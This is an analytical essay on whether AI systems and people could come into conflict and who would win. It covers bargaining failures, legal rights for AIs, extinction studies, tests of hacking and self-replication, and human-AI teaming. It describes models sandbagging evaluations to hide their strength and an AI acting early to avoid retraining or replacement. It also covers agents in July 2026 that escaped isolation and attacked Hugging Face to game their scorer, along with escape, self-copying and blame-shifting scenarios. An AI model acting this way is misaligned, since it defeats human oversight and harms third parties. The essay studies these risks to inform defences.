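People would have little reason to believe machines that told them how strong they were, because weaker machines would make the same claim to get a better deal. To prove their strength, the machines might have to reveal the weakness in human defenses that they planned to exploit, and people would then repair it. Fearon finds this problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians held the Japanese forces in contempt. Japan could not change their minds by announcing its strength, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

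People can run copies of an AI model and test what it can do, an advantage the Russians lacked. But a model that recognised a test and expected people to restrict it if it did well would have a reason to do badly.

### Shifting power

Bargains can also fail when both sides know all the facts. Suppose people and machines share resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The machines would win a war with probability 0.2 this year but 0.9 next year. If they fight, each side loses a tenth of the value still at stake, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

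| | People get | Machines get |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| People get everything this year, and the machines bargain freely next year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People get everything this year, and the two sides share equally next year | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides prefer equal sharing next year to war now, but by then people would be too weak to make the machines share equally. The machines would have a 90% chance of winning a war and could demand everything, because people's 10% chance would be worth no more than the losses from fighting. People can foresee this, so they do better by attacking while they are strong, which is worth 1.4 to them, than by waiting, which is worth 1.0.

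In such a war, as Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears an attack. People who shut down every advanced AI system because they expected to lose their bargaining power would be reasoning the same way. A machine that foresaw such a shutdown would have a reason to hide its growing abilities, which brings back the problem of hidden strength.

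An individual AI model may also be the declining side. Its developer can retrain it, or replace it with a more capable model within months. If it had goals that its successor would not share, it might have to act early, even with poor odds, or lose its chance.

Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in several kinds of dispute. The speed of AI development is therefore itself a danger. If the machines' chance of winning in the example rose only from 0.2 to 0.3, they could demand no more than 0.4 next year. People could then get as much as 1.6 from peace, more than they would get from war.

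The advantage of a surprise attack can make a bargain impossible to keep even if power is not shifting. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Suppose the machines would win with probability 0.8 if they struck first and 0.55 if people did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are dividing by fighting. The machines would attack unless they had a share of at least 0.7, and people would attack if the machines had more than 0.65, so no division would satisfy both.

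Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders believed that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. The range might be narrow between people and machines, because a shutdown by people and a cyberattack by machines both depend on surprise.

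### Legal rights for AIs

Unlike states, people and machines might have a court above them that can enforce their agreements. To make this possible, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs get the basic legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue those who wrong them, as companies can. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

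Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which people and AIs with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack. Under current law an AI owns nothing, and people may switch it off or retrain it at any time. It therefore has little to lose by attacking, and people who know this have a reason to attack first. The payoffs below are invented, but they have the structure the argument depends on.

| | No trade | Trade under enforceable contracts |
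|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3 each | 5 each |
| One attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between armed states, so both sides attack and each get a payoff of 1. Trade raises the value of peace to 5, so a side that expects peace no longer gains by attacking. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein expect many small exchanges to build the necessary trust, because each side can stop trading if the other cheats.

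A shift in power toward AIs is a serious problem for this plan. A contract protects people only while courts can enforce it or the AIs still want to trade. Property rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth, and with it the means to win a later conflict. AIs might respect the courts even then, because they would need laws to settle disputes among themselves. But they could keep those laws and drop the ones that protected people.

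It is also unclear who would hold the rights. If an AI signs a contract and then makes a thousand copies of itself, a court has to decide whether the copies share its property and debts. Fines and damages deter a company because it has assets and wants to keep operating, but a short-lived copy might not care about losing assets or being shut down.

Finally, the rights would be a concession to machines whose goals conflict with people's. If developers could align AIs reliably, people would not need to grant them rights to keep the peace, and AIs with property would compete with people for land and energy. The proposal makes most sense as a safeguard in case alignment fails, while machines are strong enough to do serious harm but still gain a lot from dealing with people.

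### Whether people would be worth sparing

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, thinks that any such period would end. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he answers the hope that machines with the whole solar system to use would leave people alone. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that spared it would give up almost nothing. Yudkowsky replies that $77 is about the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, and that the fortune's owner won't give a stranger $77 without some reason to want to, even though he can afford it.

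Yudkowsky also denies that gains from trade are such a reason. Ricardo's theorem compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of killing the other party and taking their land. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a year to the machines, while the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth 5 to them. Trading with her is better for them than ignoring her, but taking her land and energy is better still if it costs less than 4 units a year. Her work protects her only as long as it is worth more to them than the resources she uses, minus the cost of taking them.

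Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage will keep people useful, and for some years they are probably right. Machines still need people to repair robots, build chip factories and run power stations, and a war would interrupt all of this. An AI that destroyed the people who do this work before it could replace them would not survive.

Over the longer run, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to answer if the machines need nobody and care about nothing that people value. But the second condition is strict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power without wanting it strongly enough to destroy humanity. They compare it to a state, which may seek power and still care somewhat about the welfare of foreigners. When sparing people means giving up one part in 2.2 billion, even slight concern for them might be enough.

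The comparison with states is only mildly reassuring, because states consist of people and fear retaliation, yet some have still wiped out weaker peoples. To protect people, a machine's faint concern would also have to be for their welfare as they themselves understand it. A machine that wanted only to preserve some people might be satisfied with keeping very few, in conditions none of them would choose.

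### What the agents wanted in July 2026

One large attack by AI systems has given investigators some direct evidence about motive. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

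METR found that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted to learn how the marking worked so they could find another way to pass. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

They also expected the scorer to check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. The attack on an outside company grew partly out of an attempt to get past this check.

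None of this required hatred of people or a lasting ambition. The agents' goal was only to get a passing mark, and they ran for days at most. In this respect they resemble Bostrom's paperclip maker. This limited goal offered little protection, because the agents lacked information about what would meet the scoring criteria.

The incident also complicates an idea of Omohundro's. He describes a chess robot whose only goal is to raise its internal count of victories. It would stop playing and just increase the number, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for pleasure and ignores its food. Such a machine sounds useless but harmless. In July, however, software outside the agents calculated their score, so pursuing it led them into other people's computers.

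The evidence for a drive to survive is much weaker. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the others. Bostrom anticipated something like this when he wrote that software that can easily copy itself may put preserving its goals ahead of preserving any one copy. But the agents had many different tasks and ran on more than one model, so it isn't clear that they shared a goal beyond finding a way to pass.

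The attack was a conflict in the sense that the agents took something from a company without its consent, but according to METR, it was not mainly a struggle over resources or the off switch. Hacking was also more likely here than in most jobs because the agents were assigned to break into software.

METR's reading also calls for caution. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They inferred motives largely from the messages and written reasoning of the agents they were studying, which may not fully reveal what caused the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

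The investigation does not explain how the agents came to value a passing mark so highly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants future investigators to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If training rewarded the agents for passing by any available means, developers could change what they reward. But training gives an agent no reason to do a task properly as long as passing by other means earns the same mark.

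## Whether people could win a conflict with machines

People would win a conflict with machines if, once it was over, they could still decide what machines do. Winning is therefore different from surviving. After German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered. The Existential Risk Observatory notes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the raid killed 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in 8,000. Nearly all the Dutch survived the invasion, but they lost control of their country. By this standard, Butler's well-kept domestic humans would also have lost. People who could still switch off any machine would have won, even if they had suffered terrible casualties.

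### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They did not consider whether an AI would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, summarises the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe them out, and then tried to disprove this.

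They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But the team could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, or from the large-scale release of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide.

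It would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.3 billion, an AI would have to kill about 99.99994% of people, including those in communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer lists four things it would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. He thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

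The Existential Risk Observatory replies that conquerors seldom kill everyone, but do enough damage to end resistance. An AI that had gained control this way could then take as long as it liked over anything else, and it would not be limited to the methods RAND examined. This reply doesn't refute RAND's findings, because RAND deliberately studied only extinction. The findings are good evidence that a machine could not easily kill everyone in a single campaign, but they provide little evidence about whether people would stay in charge.

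Vermeer's first requirement, that a machine aim at extinction, is also open to question. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people could lose their habitat to machines that bear them no ill will, as orangutans are losing theirs to people. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Both views could be right, because the RAND scenarios describe an attack on people who still control most of the planet. A machine that already ran the world's industry might make the planet uninhabitable just by expanding that industry.

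### The case that people would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), say that humans would lose badly in a conflict with a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalrymen could not have listed the weapons that would kill them, and a defence against the three threats RAND studied might likewise fail to cover the one a superintelligence used.

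*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a computer chip work so much faster than brain cells. At a thousand times human speed, it would do almost three years' thinking in a day. An AI can also copy itself in minutes, and the copies could work without rest towards the same goal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book suggests that these advantages would let even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" defeat humanity. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also argues that human-level AIs could win through numbers and resources.

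An AI without a body could pay people to act for it, or blackmail them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked its audience for money to rent a server and eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. They think a superintelligence that started this way could go on to take over infrastructure and robots.

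They admit that they can't predict how it would win. But Stockfish, a leading chess engine, will predictably beat a human opponent even though nobody can predict its moves. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives Stockfish a rating of 3545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. By the standard formula for chess ratings, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

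In the article, the journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the analogy between chess and a conflict with machines. Chess players start with the same pieces, but people would start a conflict with nearly all the power stations, factories and soldiers. A good chess player with enough extra pieces would beat any engine. However, unlike chess pieces, power stations and soldiers can change sides.

Kraus similarly says that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells the story of an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of its developer's computers, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves. Kraus observes that each step requires overcoming an obstacle that people could strengthen. For example, AI companies and biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheaper AI models could monitor a more capable one for signs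 of malice. Developing new weapons also requires experiments, and thinking faster does not speed up an experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would use simulations, learn more from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann Hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing. By the time Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its safety tests. Real AI development was therefore more careful, although Claude had a mathematician's guidance and may have been much less capable than Sable.

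Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Vermeer says forecasters often put them between 0 and 10% by 2100, while Yudkowsky told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. No existing data could justify such a precise figure. Yudkowsky and RAND disagree mainly about how much a superior mind could achieve while people held most of the physical assets.

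### What each side holds

The table sets out who holds the main assets in late 2026 and how each could change hands or lose its value.

| Asset | Who has the advantage | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and copying | Machines | People cut the supply of chips or electricity |
| Coordination | Machines, if their copies share a goal | Other AI systems watch them and report to people |
| Skill with software | Increasingly machines | Defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses first |
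| Numbers and working bodies | People | Machines hire, deceive or coerce people, or gain capable robots |
| Power stations | People | Machines break into the controls, or owners automate the staff's work |
| Chip plants | People | Companies train AI to do what only their engineers can do now |
| Law, police and armies | People | Machines persuade officials, or governments automate their forces |

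Owners could voluntarily hand over several of these assets long before any conflict, to save money or keep up with rivals. A power company that automated its control room would weaken people's position even if the software worked perfectly, because fewer people would know how to run the station.

Machines still depend on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, discuss when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain itself and keep expanding if every human died. It would have to run mines, power stations and chip plants, and build and repair the robots that work in them. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years and thinks it might never happen.

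Lee's doubts come from watching robots spread slowly. Six years earlier, he wrote about a company whose delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He adds that much knowledge is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge because chips are in short supply, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

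A machine could also manage without capable robots if people did the physical work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Rodriguez reports a similar idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, who imagines superintelligences using phones to coach unskilled workers in converting car factories to make robots.

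The number of helpers a machine needs therefore matters a great deal. If it needs millions, it has to control something like a country, but Cotra warns that if it needs only a few hundred, it could rely on coercion or willing supporters. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low soon, because the work is spread around the world. A machine that needed ore from a mine in Chile would need someone at that mine to do whatever its robots could not.

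Robot hands still fail at most work with tools, so people have a physical advantage, but they could lose it quickly once robots improve. RAND warns that millions of robots that people have built, distributed and already put to use could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary.

### Tests of hacking and self-replication

A machine trying to gain any of these assets would probably start by breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while one from February 2026 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

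The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The attack on Hugging Face in July was more realistic evidence, since the agents broke into a working company's systems.

To survive a shutdown, a machine would also need copies of itself that people didn't control. The institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests four parts of this separately: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model out of its developer's systems, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute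 concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion may no longer hold. But succeeding at each part of a task doesn't guarantee success at the whole task, as the robots that failed to pour a drink showed. A real fugitive would also rarely get ten attempts, because a single failure could alert the people looking for it.

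### How small forces conquered empires

People who expect machines to win often point out that small forces have defeated empires. Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards while an army of some 40,000 stood nearby. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says Atahualpa thought he had little to fear. Pizarro took a huge ransom in gold for him, then executed him.

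Better weapons only partly explain the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, and according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, it was as important to Cortés's victory as military resources and strategy. Cortés and Pizarro also exploited divisions among the peoples they attacked and had local allies. Cortés's own followers were a small part of the force that defeated the Aztecs.

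By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from an epidemic. He mostly took ports rather than whole countries. But a machine that seized the main data centres and payment systems, the equivalent of ports, might still gain a great deal of power without governing anyone.

People remember the conquests that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez tried to conquer Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. An AI also runs on electricity and chips that its opponents supply, whereas the Spaniards who fought the Aztecs did not depend on them to keep Spanish swords and cannon working.

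The most useful part of the Cortés analogy is the role of his allies, because a machine would not have to defeat eight billion people if some of them helped it against the others. Cortés's allies had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, but after he won, he put them under Spanish authority. A government at war might likewise give an AI more power to defeat another government, then find that it could not take the power back.

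### Three cases

If machines were superior only in mind and people still did most physical work, people would probably win an open fight, provided they recognised the threat and agreed on what to do. They could cut the electricity, stop making chips and refuse to repair anything. Winning might do great harm, since hospitals, banks and food suppliers would also depend on the computers people switched off. A machine that understood this would avoid a fight, because it would do better to remain useful, gain people's trust and wait for them to build robots.

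If machines are superior in mind and body, they will probably win a conflict with people. They could run and guard the power stations and repair whatever people damaged, which would satisfy Vermeer's fourth requirement. People would outnumber the machines for a while, but numbers matter less once nobody needs human work. People would also still have their laws, but would need machines to enforce them. People's best hope would be that the machines did not want to fight, or still cared about people a little.

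Third, superior machines might belong to many owners with different aims. Kraus suggests that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of capable AI agents, many of which could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep these agents on their side, and that the agents might make deals with one another that left people out. Such deals would require alignment to fail in many systems at once. This is possible if the systems all come from a few companies that use similar methods, but a secret agreement would be hard to keep if even some of them were well aligned.

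In this third case machines have no reason to act together, so people would probably keep control of them for longer. Divided ownership also protects people well against a single rogue machine, but it does much less to protect them from each other. The owners who won would decide what machines did, and everyone else, possibly most people, might have no more say than if a machine had won. Owners could also fight each other with weapons that none of them fully controlled.

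### Acting early

Timing would matter more than strength in all three cases, because machines can multiply. Suppose that an AI escapes with 100 copies, that the number doubles every week, and that people can shut down 10,000 copies a week once they find out. If there are N copies at the start of a week, the number at the end is

2N − 10,000.

This is smaller than N only if N is below 10,000. The AI reaches that number after log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.6 weeks, and people who start later than that will never catch up.

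If people could shut down copies ten times as fast, the deadline would move from 6.6 weeks to 10. Noticing the escape 3.3 weeks sooner would help them just as much. Making computers harder to break into would help more. If that slowed the copies to doubling every two weeks, people would have about 15 weeks even at the original shutdown rate. In reality, the copies would eventually run out of suitable computers, since a leading model can't run on a household laptop, but by then the AI might control most of the computers that could run it.

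An exercise at RAND supports this reasoning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought that if rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted the government to prepare by strengthening infrastructure, improving its ability to analyse AI systems and attacks, and writing a detailed plan. These were opinions about an invented crisis, and the organisers had chosen how far the attack had spread.

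The remaining options at that stage are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the global internet, detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to disable electronics, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. The first two would also disable much of what people need to organise a defence and feed themselves. The third would require people to trust another powerful AI during the crisis.

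Earlier measures are cheaper, and some are worth taking whether or not a machine ever attacks. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, which would also protect people from each other. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would work whether a criminal, a rogue state or an ambitious company had sent it or nobody controlled it.

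If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, however, such defences would fail against weapons nobody had thought of, and the only safe time to act is before a superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute Yudkowsky and Soares lead, proposes an international halt to dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without these risks. Current, safe uses would be left alone. Governments could pursue both a halt and better defences, but the halt matters more if machines would quickly become self-sufficient, and the defences if Lee is right that this will take decades.

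### A contest that nobody notices

Acting early depends on knowing that a conflict has begun. In the RAND exercise, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A machine could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a hostile government. In the story of Sable, intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but always blame human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that already knows what AI can do. Investigators did trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, though those agents had not spent years planning how to avoid suspicion.

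There might also be no attack to detect. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could use the media to shape people's beliefs so that they never try to resist. People could also lose control through gradual disempowerment, in which each decision to rely on machines looks sensible at the time. Better defences against hacking would not prevent that, because it involves no break-in.

Kraus expects people to notice that something is wrong before superintelligence arrives, because job losses, scams and autonomous weapons will alarm them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that alarm would lead to a good response. The pauses of 2026 suggest that visible incidents make companies more careful, at least for a few weeks. But a machine willing to wait would have learned from those pauses to avoid causing visible incidents.

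People therefore need warnings that don't depend on catching a machine misbehaving. Cotra proposes mapping everything AI depends on, from mines to power stations, and tracking how many people it still needs. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, people would know they were losing their main advantage.

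## Whether people can keep up by joining with machines

People could try to share the machines' advantages instead of defending their own. They could work in teams with AI, connect their brains to it, or turn themselves into software. There is plenty of evidence about the first proposal, some about the second, and almost none about the third.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess program during the games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the programs they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

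Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments let people and computers enter in any combination. The mixed teams, nicknamed centaurs, did better than the best players or the best programs alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first tournament. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *AI in Chess* (2026) reprints his conclusion.

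The programs of the time already played better than people, so the human members directed the programs rather than looking for better moves themselves. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that a person usually decided which program to follow when two of them disagreed. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these teams, reports that people could also make a program look more deeply at a promising line or guide it through a long endgame.

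It is hard to measure how much this helped, because only an engine is strong enough to judge the moves. Many of the teams had used the engine Rybka, so a comparison judged by a later version of Rybka could be biased. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* therefore repeats such a comparison with a different engine, Stockfish.

As chess engines improved, it stopped helping to have people choose between them. Choosing between engines has since become useful again, but a program now does it. Researchers combined up to ten AI systems with different strategies, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that when one got stuck the program turned to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

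### When a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

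This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both effects with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
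| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Telling them how confident the AI was or how it reached its answer made no significant difference on average.

A little algebra shows what a person has to do to be useful. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases. The person checking it corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share s of its right answers. Together they are right in a share

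p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

of cases. This is more than p only if (1 − p)c is greater than ps, which means that she corrects more answers than she spoils. If the AI is right 73% of the time and she catches half of its mistakes, she can afford to spoil up to 18% of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she can afford to spoil only 0.5%.

A person can pass this test without being smarter than the machine if she has information it lacks, such as what a patient is afraid of. She has no such advantage in chess, because the engine has the full position. Alpöge seems to have passed the test early in his work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis, but probably passed it less often near the end.

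The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them used much weaker AI than exists now. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to the person and others to the AI. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. People and AI together did significantly better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options. The results may therefore be due more to a poor way of organising teams than to teamwork itself. But better organisation won't help for long if there are fewer and fewer things that people do better than AI.

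### Programmers and their reviewers

Newer evidence comes mainly from programming. Early experiments found that AI made programmers 21–56% faster at isolated tasks, but the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that it made them 19% slower. None of these studies tested the models of late 2025 and 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and colleagues normally review it before accepting it.

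By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. AI probably accounts for only part of this. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months, their preferred estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods suggested increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

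By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and people struggled to check them all. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before went without human review. People also commented on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

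Quality showed no clear decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to repair a change after the AI wrote it. Perhaps the human reviewers had been catching little that a machine would miss. But these measures can't detect code that works today and will be hard to maintain in five years. Also, if nobody has read the code, fewer people will know enough to correct the AI later.

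Reviewers of open-source software also seem to be giving up checks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed changes to the code) made with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. When people worked without AI, contributors with little stake waited longer than core members.

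Working with a machine can make a person far more productive without letting her keep up with machines that work alone, because a team's slowest member limits its speed. Suppose directing and checking the work takes her a fifth of the time the whole job used to take. Even if the machine did the rest instantly, the team would be only five times as fast as she was alone. A machine that worked without her would not have this limit, so a firm that wanted to go faster would have to drop the checks or give them to another machine.

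### The case for connecting brains to computers

Elon Musk thinks the way people communicate makes them slow partners for machines. He founded Neuralink to build a fast link between brains and computers, so that people could live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow." Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that, after the second implant, he predicted such devices would beat existing speed records by orders of magnitude.

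In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s microscopic robots will link the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. The computers would act as additional layers of the brain, and people would do much of their thinking there. He predicts that this will make human intelligence a million times greater by 2045.

Existing devices are medical. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve commercial use of an implant that requires brain surgery, according to Reuters' *Beijing-backed brain chip firm says it is 3 years behind Musk's Neuralink* (2026). The coin-sized implant sits on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove for people with spinal cord injuries. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported in July that a paralysed patient in Shanghai was the first to receive an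 approved implant of this kind.

Neuralink is still testing its brain implants. In late November it announced that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and that people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible for the trial.

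These implants can restore lost abilities, but they aren't yet faster than healthy hands and voices. The table combines figures from *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* (Scientific American), *Neuralink* (Tesla Mag, 2026), which compiles Neuralink's own claims, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024).

| Method | Words a minute | Share of words wrong |
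|---|---|---|
| Implant, accurate typing | 22 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink implant, typing with ten imagined fingers | up to 40 | not given |
| Implant in a speech area of the brain | 78 | 25% |
| Advanced typist | 120 | not given |
| Recommended speed for a narrator | 160 | not given |

The newest results are promising but preliminary. On 26 November a team in Shanghai said that a woman with ALS could produce about 80 Mandarin characters a minute with over 95% accuracy by attempting to speak, and about 110 with over 90% accuracy by speaking silently. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) notes that the results came from one patient and the team had not published a paper.

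Some investors want to go beyond medicine. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs in January 2026, and BioWorld reports that the company plans high-bandwidth interfaces that integrate with advanced AI and are accessible to everyone.

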